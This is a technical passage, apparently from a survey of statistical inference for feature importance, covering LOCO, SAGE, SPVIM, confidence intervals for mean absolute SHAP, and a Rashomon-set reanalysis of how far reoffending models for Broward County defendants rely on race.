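Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, provides a convenient example for comparing the scores. The model is 2x₁ + x₃, and a third variable, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but is not in the model. All the variables have a variance of 1. If the outcome equals the model's output plus noise, the scores are:

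| Variable | Conditional SAGE (equal to SPVIM here) | Marginal SAGE | LOCO | Normalised LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.72 | 4 | 1.44 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The LOCO score of x₁ is 2² × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44, because x₂ explains 64% of the variance of x₁. Dividing the score by the unexplained variance, 0.36, brings it back to 2² = 4.

Normalised LOCO has drawbacks too. Outside linear models, correlation still affects it. For identical variables, it is zero divided by zero, although Verdinelli and Wasserman think this correctly signals that their separate importance can't be estimated. Errors in the fitted model can also distort the score. In a simulation with 21 correlated variables, standard random forests underestimated it, more so as the correlation rose. The underestimation stopped when Verdinelli and Wasserman fitted a linear regression first and applied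 the forest to the residuals. LOCO also has the same problem with intervals near zero. They widen the interval to address this, but call the remedy ad hoc, along with two others, one of which estimates the two accuracies behind a LOCO score on separate parts of the data.

To remove the correlation entirely, they also consider what LOCO would be if the variable were independent of the rest. But this requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly ever occur, and they consider it too unreliable for general use.

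### The case for shared credit

A defender of SPVIM can reply that the score is meant to measure information, and a correlated variable does carry information. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that giving shared credit to a proxy "is not an error" and that the right measure depends on the decision.

In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two unrelated variables, Z and W, plus noise, and a proxy Q has a correlation of 0.8 with Z. Q adds nothing once Z and W are known, so its LOCO score is zero, but its Shapley importance is 0.11 out of a total of 1. A hospital that records W and Q but not Z could use them to explain 64% of the variation in the product, so a score of zero would undervalue Q there.

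The reply works well for the Glasgow Coma Scale. Dropping any one of its three summaries (mean, minimum and maximum) while keeping the other two would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. LOCO could therefore rank all three near the bottom, although together they describe the best predictor of death. But a hospital that already records everything else and wants to know whether one more test is worth paying for should use LOCO, as Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also recommend.

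Despite the reply, SPVIM is still unsuitable for showing that a model uses a sensitive attribute. In the earlier example of group and postcode, postcode completely determines the outcome, yet group receives 32% of the credit. Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve this problem. Gnasso constructed intervals for conditional SAGE in simulations where the model ignores x₂. With 500 cases, the interval for x₂ still excluded zero in all 60 datasets, compared with only 5% of datasets under marginal removal.

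Strong correlation can also make the intervals unreliable. When Gnasso raised the correlation between two variables to 0.9, the 95% intervals for conditional SAGE covered the true values only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not improve coverage. Williamson and Feng use a different estimator, but they simulated correlations only up to 0.7, so the coverage of their intervals for the highly correlated summaries in the mortality study is unknown.

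Gnasso recommends giving a group of variables a single importance score when their correlations are about 0.9 or more. Williamson and Feng's method allows this, for example by treating all the readings from one medical device as one player. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest grouping for LOCO as well. In the mortality study, grouping would replace three overlapping importance scores for the Glasgow Coma Scale with one, which is closer to what a hospital needs when deciding whether to record the scale.

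## Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

SPVIM's intervals account for both a limited number of patients and imperfect models, but they apply to gains in accuracy, while most rankings use mean absolute SHAP. Whitehouse and colleagues provide what they describe as the first confidence intervals for the population value of mean absolute SHAP. They do the same for mean squared SHAP, which averages the squared SHAP values.

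### The fitted model and the true function

Their target is the mean absolute SHAP of the true regression function, with marginal removal. This can differ greatly from the mean absolute SHAP of a fitted model. In the earlier fair-coin example, the fitted model relied on an unrelated variable and had a mean absolute SHAP of 0.1. Because every SHAP value is +0.1 or −0.1, an interval for this fixed model would run from 0.1 to 0.1. The true regression function is 0.5 for everyone, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.

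An auditor needs the first number, which describes a fixed model, because that model uses the variable. Neuhof and Benjamini's rank intervals for the bike model also describe a fixed model. A doctor deciding which patient characteristics to consider before prescribing a risky drug, an example from Whitehouse and colleagues, needs the second number.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes a test that combines the two perspectives. It keeps the trained model fixed, computes SHAP values for new people and regresses their outcomes on those values. In the coin example, new tosses are unrelated to the SHAP values, so the variable's coefficient would be close to zero. The test can expose a variable that the model uses without benefit, but it cannot detect information that the model missed.

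### Why plugging in a fitted model fails

Averaging the absolute values of SHAP estimates from a fitted model can overstate a variable's importance, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The usual standard error doesn't account for this bias. Suppose a variable has no effect, but its estimated SHAP values contain normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their absolute values would average 0.05 × √(2/π), or about 0.04. With 10,000 people, the 95% interval would run from 0.0393 to 0.0405, even though the true value is zero. Using more people's SHAP values would narrow the interval without removing the bias. The irrelevant variable would also rank above one with a true, precisely estimated mean absolute SHAP of 0.03.

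Random errors affect mean absolute SHAP less when the true SHAP values are far from zero, because positive and negative errors cancel out. Systematic errors still matter. Many learning algorithms shrink effects to avoid overfitting, and if SHAP values of ±0.30 shrink to ±0.25, mean absolute SHAP falls by 0.05.

The usual interval is valid only if such errors are much smaller than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n (0.01 for 10,000 people). Whitehouse and colleagues point out that even a simple model of the correct form generally can't meet this requirement, because its errors shrink no faster than 1/√n. SPVIM avoids the problem because prediction errors affect it only through their squares, which shrink faster.

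### Two correction terms

Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. Their method calculates a score from two people at a time:

score = |φ̂(X)|^p + γ(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α(X′) × [Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

The power p is 1 for mean absolute SHAP and 2 for mean squared SHAP. The other symbols are:

- X and X′, the inputs of the first and second person, and Y′, the second person's outcome
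- μ̂, the estimated regression function
- φ̂(X), the first person's estimated SHAP value
- ψ(X, X′), the first person's Shapley value under μ̂ when all missing inputs come from the second person
- γ(X), the slope, or how much |φ̂(X)|^p changes for a small change in φ̂(X)
- α(X′), a weight that converts an error in the predicted outcome into its effect on the final average

The first correction compares the estimated SHAP values with those that μ̂ implies. The second compares μ̂ with actual outcomes.

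A model with one variable illustrates the two corrections. The variable is +1 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The average outcome is 0.30 above the overall mean in one half and 0.30 below it in the other, so the true SHAP values are ±0.30. Suppose μ̂ implies SHAP values of ±0.20, while a separately trained estimate φ̂ gives ±0.25. For squares, the slope is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in absolute value, so the first correction is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.025. With a single variable, α equals the slope, so the second correction is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05.

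| Step | Mean squared SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected estimate | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| First correction | −0.025 | −0.05 |
| Second correction | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.0875 | 0.30 |
| True value | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The remaining error in the mean square is 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 error in φ̂. The score is Neyman orthogonal, which means that small errors in the estimated functions have no first-order effect on the result. The mean absolute value is exactly right here because every SHAP value is far from zero and has the correct sign.

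### Pairs of people and separate data

The score depends on two people because marginal removal fills one person's missing inputs with another's. Whitehouse and colleagues average it over all pairs in the sample, using each pair in both directions. This average is a U-statistic. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, but they are not independent, since each person belongs to 999 of them. Treating them as independent could make the standard error about 20 times too small.

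In large samples, the average over pairs provably behaves like an ordinary average with one term per person. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of those terms. Each term reflects the person's own SHAP value, the random part of their outcome and their role as a source of replacement inputs. The usual standard error for a fixed model includes only the variation in people's own SHAP values.

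Gnasso also uses a U-statistic for conditional SAGE, but to correct a different error. Conditional SAGE estimates a prediction by averaging a few random draws, and the variance of that average adds to the expected squared loss. Ten draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 would add 0.2²/10 = 0.004 on average.

Whitehouse and colleagues require the functions to be estimated on data independent of the people in the pairs. A flexible model can partly memorise its training outcomes, so Y′ − μ̂(X′) would be too small on the training records and the second correction would correct too little. An analyst with 10,000 records might use half to estimate the functions and the other half to compute the interval.

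### The corner at zero

The correction relies on the slope of the absolute value, which is undefined at zero and jumps there from −1 to +1. A tiny error in an estimated SHAP value near zero can therefore reverse the correction. The problem would disappear if all SHAP values were well away from zero, but Whitehouse and colleagues consider that unrealistic because a variable may be irrelevant for some people.

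They replace |u| with a smooth function, |u| × tanh(β|u|). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as |u| grows, and β controls how quickly. The table compares the smooth function with |u|.

| Absolute SHAP value | Substitute, β = 10 | Substitute, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.300 |

A larger β brings the substitute closer to the absolute value but makes it bend more sharply near zero, which magnifies errors in the estimated SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore let β grow with the sample size n. If SHAP values very close to zero are not unusually common, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) but slower than √n. With 10,000 people, n^(1/4) is 10 and √n is 100, but the theorem restricts only the growth rate, so the analyst must still choose β. People whose SHAP values are exactly zero cause no smoothing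 bias, because the substitute is also zero at zero.

Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP require more accurate estimates of the SHAP values than those for mean squared SHAP, which needs no smoothing. The typical error of the estimates must shrink faster than n^(−3/8) for mean absolute SHAP, even in this favourable case, but only faster than n^(−1/4) for mean squared SHAP, as for SPVIM. An analyst could choose mean squared SHAP for this reason, but it gives more weight to rare, large effects. Of the two variables compared earlier, one moves every prediction by 1 point and the other moves 1% of them by 100 points, so their mean squares are 1 and 100.

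In the earlier example of an irrelevant variable with errors of 0.05, the correction reduces the bias but does not remove it. With β = 10 and perfect correction weights, the average estimate moves from 0.04 to about −0.014, although mean absolute SHAP cannot be negative. Only more accurate SHAP estimates can bring the average estimate close to zero.

An irrelevant variable also makes the interval's standard error unreliable. Its true SHAP values are all zero, so σ is zero and the normal approximation fails. Williamson and Feng solved a similar problem for SPVIM by splitting the patients. Whitehouse and colleagues instead set a minimum value for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. They don't recommend a particular minimum, and they leave a formal test of zero importance to future work.

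### Mixed combinations must be possible

Marginal removal creates hybrid cases. A fitted model returns an output for any of them, but the true regression function is the average outcome among people with a given combination of feature values, so it is undefined for combinations that never occur. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore assume that every hybrid is possible in the population.

Many datasets violate this assumption. In the intensive-care study, the inputs included the minimum, mean and maximum of each patient's heart rate. A hybrid could combine one patient's minimum with a lower maximum from another, which is impossible for a real patient.

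The hybrids' combinations must also not be too rare in the data, because α depends on the ratio of a combination's frequency among the hybrids to its frequency in the data. In the group and postcode example, the variables agree for 90% of people. Each of the two mismatched combinations makes up 5% of the population but 25% of the hybrids, a ratio of 5. If the variables agreed for 99% of people, the ratio would be 50, and the interval would depend heavily on the outcomes of a few unusual people.

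Whitehouse and colleagues require these ratios to have a finite average when raised to a power slightly above 2. They call this condition mild, but for two normally distributed variables it holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, combinations such as a high value of one variable and a low value of the other are so much rarer in the data than among the hybrids that the average squared ratio is infinite. This is a serious restriction for real data, where correlations above 0.5 are common.

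The other, more familiar assumptions are that outcomes lie between fixed limits and that the estimates of the regression function and the correction weights improve quickly enough as the sample grows. Faster improvement in one can make up for slower improvement in the other.

### What the experiment tested

Whitehouse and colleagues have not tested how often their intervals cover the true value. Their only experiment examines an earlier step, learning the function that gives each person's SHAP value. The simple method first trains one neural network to estimate the regression function, then trains a second to predict ψ(X, X′) from X, so that the second learns the average over X′. Any error in the first network passes into the SHAP estimates. Their alternative adds a correction to the loss, based on the first network's errors and the relative frequency of each hybrid.

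They simulated five correlated normal variables and an outcome that depended on them through sines, cosines and products. The task was to learn the second variable's SHAP values at 200 points. They used sample sizes from 500 to 20,000 and repeated each run with six random seeds. One version split the data between the two networks, and the other used all the data for both.

| Method | Mean squared error, 500 cases | Mean squared error, 20,000 cases |
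|---|---|---|
| Simple loss, split data | 1.745 | 0.288 |
| Corrected loss, all data used twice | 0.681 | 0.141 |

The better method had about half the error at the largest sample size, but the table combines the effects of two changes. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved accuracy and that reusing the data helped most in small samples. However, the theory for the intervals requires independent data. The simulation also favoured the correction because the variables were normal, as the correction assumed.

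The results give little reason to trust confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP. With 40 times as much data, the better method's root mean squared error fell by a factor of 2.2. It would fall by a factor of 2.5 if it were proportional to n^(−1/4), and by a factor of 4 if it were proportional to n^(−3/8). Six seeds are too few to establish a long-run rate, but the intervals have only theoretical support, and their reliability at ordinary sample sizes will remain unknown until someone measures their coverage.

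### Intervals for one person

In *Shapley Curves*, Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) construct a confidence interval for an individual SHAP value at one chosen set of inputs. Their target also comes from the true regression function, but they use conditional removal.

The estimate of a SHAP value at one point depends mainly on people with similar inputs, whereas a population average uses everyone's data. If only 1% of 10,000 records are similar enough to be informative, the estimate at that point is about as precise as one from 100 records. Because the estimate relies on similar records, its standard error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

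Miftachov and colleagues analyse two estimators. One fits a separate regression for every set of variables, while the other fits a single regression and averages out the missing variables. In large samples, both have the same variance, but the second has more bias because a regression on all the variables smooths too heavily for the smaller sets. They build the interval with a wild bootstrap, which creates new outcomes by multiplying the regression's errors by random numbers. They apply the method to vehicle prices. Whitehouse and colleagues object that the method requires either an unmanageable number of regressions or knowledge of how the variables depend on one another.

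In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) construct a prediction interval for the next person's SHAP value, rather than a confidence interval for the mean absolute value. They fit a model on half the data and compute a variable's SHAP values on the other half. With 999 values in that half, the 90% interval runs from the 50th smallest to the 950th smallest. The next person's value is equally likely to have any rank among these values, so it falls in the interval at least 90% of the time.

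More data would make the limits more stable but would not shrink the range to a point, because SHAP values differ between people. A range that includes zero does not show that a variable is unimportant. In the coin example, the range would be −0.1 to +0.1, although the variable moves every prediction. Watson and colleagues treat a narrow range around zero as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a variable is uninformative. The 90% coverage guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so coverage could be lower in a particular age group.

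### Importance for treatment effects

Doctors may also want to know which characteristics make a treatment work better for some people than for others. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) replaces the predicted outcome with the difference between a person's expected outcomes with and without treatment. A variable's Shapley value then measures its contribution to that difference.

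The Shapley value as a function of a person's characteristics may be too irregular for an accurate interval. Morzywołek and colleagues therefore smooth it by averaging over people, with more weight on those similar to the person in question. With a suitable weighting, the smoothed function is zero everywhere only if the original is, so testing whether the smoothed function is zero everywhere also tests this for the original. But their confidence intervals are for the size of the smoothed function, not for mean absolute SHAP.

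In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the test controlled false positives but often missed real effects in the smaller samples. The importance scores use conditional removal, so a variable that does not itself change the treatment effect can still be important if it is correlated with one that does.

They applied the method to 597 previously infected participants in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The outcome was the level of antibodies against the Omicron BA.1 variant six weeks after the first dose. The Shapley measure gave evidence of importance for two of six characteristics, country and the initial level of those antibodies. The vaccine had a larger effect on people who started with lower levels.

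*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) gives intervals for a different quantity, each variable's share of R² in a linear regression, and also provides a test of whether two shares differ.

### Which variables make a prediction uncertain?

The intervals above all measure uncertainty in a SHAP value or an average of SHAP values. Other research uses Shapley values to explain why a prediction is uncertain.

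In an example from Watson and colleagues, two variables, X and Z, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so ordinary SHAP gives Z a score of zero. Yet about 95% of outcomes fall within 0.2 of the prediction when Z is 0.1, and within 1.8 when Z is 0.9.

Replacing the prediction in the value function with the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, gives Z credit. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal outcome adds one bit of entropy. Relative to the average uncertainty, Z's Shapley value is then −1.9 bits when Z is 0.1 and +1.3 bits when Z is 0.9, while X's is zero.

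In a larger simulation, five variables determined the average outcome and five others determined its spread. Watson and colleagues trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. In each model, the SHAP values of the five variables irrelevant to that model's target clustered around zero. An analyst who saw only the first model's scores might therefore discard the variables that show when its predictions are unreliable.

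Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, explain the width of a prediction interval. They refit the model for every set of variables and use held-out cases to set each interval's width. If an interval for a river's level is 40 cm wide with no variables and 10 cm wide with all of them, the Shapley values add up to −30 cm. The method can also explain the upper limit alone, which may matter more for flood risk. In the simplest version, all intervals have the same width, so every prediction gets the same explanation. Other versions let the width vary with the inputs.

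A contribution of −12 cm for rainfall is also an estimate and would differ with another training sample. Il Idrissi and colleagues provide guarantees for the error from sampling the orders of the variables, but an interval for rainfall's contribution in the population would also have to account for the uncertainty from limited data.

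## Recidivism in Broward County: race across 350 nearly optimal models

Intervals for mean absolute SHAP don't account for the many models that predict almost as well as the fitted one but may rely on different variables. Researchers have studied this problem with criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to find out whether predicting reoffending requires using race.

### The defendants

The records cover people scored in 2013 and 2014 by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica used names and dates of birth to match the scores to criminal records on the county clerk's website, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was racially biased, and the dataset became a standard test case for fairness research.

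Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, predicted reoffending within two years for 7,214 of these defendants from six yes/no variables: whether the person was 20 or younger, was African American, was male, had a prior criminal record, had a juvenile record, and faced a misdemeanour charge. In the records, 55% of African American defendants and 41% of the others reoffended.

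The data have known faults. Reoffending here means that the authorities recorded a new offence, so differences in policing affect both the outcome and the criminal histories. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The error raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Ning and colleagues' rate is 48.1%, so they may also have included people who reoffended after more than two years.

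The summary table also seems to have its yes and no labels reversed for both kinds of criminal history, since it lists 86.5% of defendants as having a juvenile record. Swapping the labels of a yes/no variable does not change its importance scores, but it makes the table unreliable for judging the direction of either variable's effect.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) describes how race could predict reoffending without affecting it. In its hypothetical example, people who have committed a crime before are more likely to commit another, whatever their race or age, but courts more often convict those who are young or Black. Conviction records therefore miss some past crimes. One accurate model might rely mainly on race, another on age and a third on prior convictions, and an analyst who saw only the first would conclude that race was essential.

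### Race in the best model

Ning and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up one coefficient per variable to get the log-odds of reoffending. They trained it on 90% of the defendants and kept the other 721 for measuring importance. In nliulab's *ShapleyVIC for Variable Importance Assessment*, the research group's tutorial on the same data, race has a coefficient of 0.416 (standard error 0.053, p < 0.001). This means the odds of reoffending are about 52% higher for an African American defendant than for another defendant with the same values for the other five variables.

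For a yes/no variable in a linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value under marginal removal is the size of the coefficient times 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in one of the two categories. The table applies this formula to the tutorial's coefficients. The last column estimates how much the average loss on the 6,493 training cases would rise if the analyst dropped the variable and refitted the model. It uses the standard approximation z²/(2n), where z is the coefficient divided by its standard error and n is the number of cases.

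| Variable | Size of coefficient | Smaller category | Mean absolute SHAP, log-odds | Rise in loss if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior record | 0.85 | 29.8% | 0.36 | 2.4% |
| Race | 0.42 | 48.8% | 0.21 | 0.7% |
| Juvenile record | 0.86 | 13.5% | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| Gender | 0.38 | 19.3% | 0.12 | 0.4% |
| Current charge | 0.25 | 35.3% | 0.12 | 0.3% |
| Age | 1.50 | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.8% |

Race ranks second and age last, as in Ning and colleagues' SHAP analysis. Race ranks second partly because people are evenly split between its two categories, so it shifts everyone's prediction. Age has by far the largest coefficient but matters for few people's predictions.

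### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f of a chosen class that satisfies:

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(f*)

L is the loss, f* is the best model in the class and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. Ning and colleagues used logistic regression as the class and a margin of 5%.

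The last column of the table shows that an analyst could drop any one of the six variables and stay within that margin. There is therefore a nearly optimal model without race, but there is also one without prior record, the most important variable.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the range of a variable's importance over the whole Rashomon set. They measure a model's reliance on a variable by scrambling its values across people and dividing the new loss by the original loss, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest ratio in the set to the highest.

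For example, suppose two identical variables, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1, and the outcome equals x₁ plus noise with variance 1. Every model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ predicts equally well. With squared error, its reliance is 1 + 2w² on x₁ and 1 + 2(1 − w)² on x₂. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, model class reliance is [1, 3] for both variables.

Every good model relies on at least one of the two variables, which these two intervals don't show. Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud keeps this information by recording each model's reliance on all the variables together. Here the cloud is a curve that runs from (3, 1) through (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 3), so reliance on one variable rises as reliance on the other falls.

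### Limits on how far COMPAS relies on race

Fisher and colleagues used the Broward data to study COMPAS itself, whose formula is a trade secret. For 3,373 African American and white defendants, they predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending rather than whether the defendants reoffended. Their models were flexible regressions on age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They set the margin for nearly optimal models at about 10% of the loss.

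| Variables scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the squared error of any good model in this class by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three variables raises it by at least 77%. The bootstrap interval is wider because it also reflects the limited number of defendants. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score.

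To apply these limits to COMPAS, they assume that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody can check this without access to COMPAS. In their simulations, the intervals still covered the true reliance when the model class was moderately wrong, but they were two to four times as wide as standard bootstrap intervals. When the class was badly wrong, the intervals failed to cover the true reliance, and larger samples generally made coverage worse. They also warn that prior offences can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups.

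### The cloud for reoffending

Dong and Rudin modeled reoffending itself, using the same 7,214 defendants and six variables that Ning and colleagues later used. To find the good logistic regressions, they drew random coefficients around the best-fitting values, discarded those whose loss was too high, fitted an ellipsoid to the rest and drew again from a slightly larger ellipsoid. They repeated this until the boundary settled.

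Reliance on prior record reached about 1.13 in some models, the highest of any variable, while reliance on age and on race reached only about 1.05. For each of the four plotted variables (age, race, prior record and gender), some good models did not rely on that variable at all, although only a few did without prior record. The class of small decision trees also contained good models that did not use race.

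Race and prior record substituted for each other to some extent in the cloud. Models whose reliance on prior record was near its maximum relied less on race. But where reliance on race was close to its maximum of 1.05, reliance on prior record was still between 1.025 and 1.075, so the two were about equally important. This pattern is weaker than Dong and Rudin's summary, which says that race tends to be important only when prior record is not.

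### Drawing 350 models

The cloud has no standard errors and uses scrambling, which removes one variable at a time. Ning and colleagues replaced scrambling with SAGE values, which divide a model's reduction in loss among its variables. They call the result the Shapley variable importance cloud, or ShapleyVIC. For the Broward data, they:

1. fitted the best logistic regression, with coefficients β* and an estimated covariance matrix Σ*, which holds the squared standard errors and shows how errors in the coefficients go together
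2. picked a random number k between 0.5 and about 80, and drew new coefficients from a normal distribution with mean β* and covariance kΣ*
3. rejected the new model if its training loss was more than 5% above the minimum
4. repeated steps 2 and 3 for 800 draws and picked 350 of the surviving models at random
5. computed the six SAGE values of each model on the 721 held-out defendants, with a standard error for each value

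The multiplier k spreads out the draws. With k = 1, they would vary only as much as the usual standard errors imply, and almost all the race coefficients would lie between 0.31 and 0.52. With k = 80, the standard deviation is about nine times as large (√80). The analyst raises the upper limit for k until the models' losses fill the range between the minimum and the 5% margin.

### Pooling the scores

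Ning and colleagues combined the 350 scores for a variable using random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to pool results from clinical trials. They treat each model as a study. A model's true score θ_m comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance τ², and its estimated score x_m differs from θ_m by a random error with standard error σ_m.

The scores vary both because the models differ and because each score contains error. To separate the two, let w_m = 1/σ_m² and let x̄ be the average of the scores with these weights. For M models:

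Q = Σ w_m (x_m − x̄)²

τ² = (Q − (M − 1)) / C, with C = Σ w_m − Σ w_m² / Σ w_m

If the models did not differ, Q would be about M − 1, so only the excess counts towards τ². If there is no excess, τ² is zero. The pooled score is a new average with weights 1/(σ_m² + τ²), and its variance V is one divided by the sum of those weights. The 95% prediction interval for the score of another model is:

pooled score ± t × √(V + τ²)

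Here t is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with M − 2 degrees of freedom.

If five models score 0.010, 0.006, 0.002, −0.002 and −0.006, each with a standard error of 0.002, their mean is 0.002. Each weight is 1/0.002² = 250,000 and the squared deviations add up to 0.00016, so Q is 40. C is 1,000,000, so τ² = (40 − 4)/1,000,000 = 0.000036 and the standard deviation between models is 0.006. V is (0.000004 + 0.000036)/5 = 0.000008. With three degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, and the prediction interval is 0.002 ± 3.18 × √0.000044, or about −0.019 to 0.023.

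A confidence interval for the mean score omits τ² from the last step, which gives 0.002 ± 1.96 × √0.000008, or about −0.004 to 0.008. The difference between the two intervals grows with the number of models. With 350 models that have the same mean and spread, the confidence interval shrinks to 0.0013 to 0.0027, which excludes zero. The prediction interval shrinks only to about −0.010 to 0.014, because drawing more models doesn't reduce the differences between them.

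### From second place to non-significant

Ning and colleagues call a variable's overall importance significant only if its whole prediction interval lies above zero. Race was not significant because its interval contained zero, and its average score was slightly negative. Juvenile record and prior record had the highest scores, which were similar. Age was significant although it ranked last by mean absolute SHAP. Gender and current charge had intervals entirely below zero.

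They conclude that race's importance in the single best model "was likely a random noise", but the evidence does not support this. Race's coefficient is almost eight times its standard error, which would practically never happen by chance if race carried no information about recorded reoffending in these data.

The comparison with SHAP also changes both the number of models, from one to 350, and the importance measure, from mean absolute SHAP to SAGE. SAGE can be negative for a variable that a model relies on, as with the fair coin. To isolate the effect of adding models, Ning and colleagues would have to compare the SAGE value of race in the best model with the pooled value, or pool mean absolute SHAP over the 350 models.

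A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. It assumes that race is unrelated to the other variables and that risks are close to 50%. The middle row shows the best model.

| Race coefficient | Rise in loss when race is scrambled | Approximate SAGE value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.005 | −0.006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.83 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 0.031 | −0.014 |

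Scrambling gives the highest score to the model that uses race most. SAGE gives that model the lowest score, because the model exaggerates the difference between the groups so much that its predictions would be better without race. A pooled SAGE value near zero can therefore average over models that ignore race, models that use it in the wrong direction, and models that rely on it far too heavily, which are the ones that would worry an auditor most.

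The 5% margin allows all of these coefficients because it is much looser than it sounds. Predicting a 48% risk for every defendant gives an average loss of 0.69. The best model's loss is about 0.64, judging from its coefficients, so the margin is about 0.03, more than half of the reduction in loss from all six variables together. By the same approximation as before, the race coefficient of a "nearly optimal" model can be anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.5. Such a model could therefore predict that African American defendants have anywhere from half to more than four times the odds of reoffending of otherwise similar defendants.

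Fisher and colleagues show that a margin of 3.84/(2n) would reproduce an ordinary 95% confidence interval for a coefficient, provided the model is correct. Here that margin is about 0.0003, roughly a hundredth of the one Ning and colleagues used. With it, every model in the set would use race in the same direction and to a similar degree. A 5% margin can still be reasonable if a court would accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for some other benefit, but the resulting interval reflects the court's tolerance more than uncertainty about the data.

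The variables are only mildly correlated in this dataset, and correlation is not the main cause of the spread. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that in common model classes, every model has a counterpart that swaps the roles of two variables and so reverses their ranking. The counterpart predicts as well as the original only if the two variables are interchangeable, and race and prior record are far from interchangeable.

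### One test set for all the models

Meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own patients, but all 350 models use the same 721 defendants. If race happens to predict reoffending less well among these people than in the county as a whole, its importance score is too low in every model, and drawing more models does not correct this. SAGE's standard errors reflect only the error from approximate computation, so they do not account for this possibility.

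In the best model, race shifts a typical defendant's log-odds by about 0.2, which raises or lowers that person's loss by about 0.1. Over the 721 people in the test set, the average change has a standard error of about 0.1/√721, or 0.004. Dropping race raises the average loss by only about 0.005, so the contribution of race is barely distinguishable from zero with a test set of this size.

The intervals for gender and current charge suggest a problem of this kind. Taken literally, they mean that almost every good model would predict better without these variables, although both were highly significant in the training data. Either the 721 defendants are unusual or the software's approximation lowers the scores.

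In nliulab's tutorial, race was again non-significant in a rerun with 250 models, but age was no longer significant either. The tutorial attributes this to sparse data, since only 20 of the 721 people were 20 or younger. Race also remained non-significant under a stricter definition of a good model, which requires an AUC within the 95% confidence interval of the best model's AUC, even though the six models listed all have positive race coefficients, from 0.05 to 0.75. This again suggests that the way the models were drawn is not the whole explanation.

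The width of the interval depends on how the models are drawn. A Rashomon set doesn't assign probabilities to its models, so the analyst has to choose the distribution from which "the next model" is drawn. Fisher and colleagues avoid this choice by reporting only the two ends of the range.

A prediction interval that contains zero also doesn't settle whether some good models rely on race. In the worked example with a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.006, about 63% of models would have a positive score. The upper end of model class reliance is a better test, and Dong and Rudin's value of 1.05 shows that some good models rely on race. The most direct evidence on whether race is needed for prediction is the 0.7% rise in loss when the analyst leaves it out. That rise is small, but the result applies only to logistic regressions on these six crude variables.

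### When the set itself is unstable

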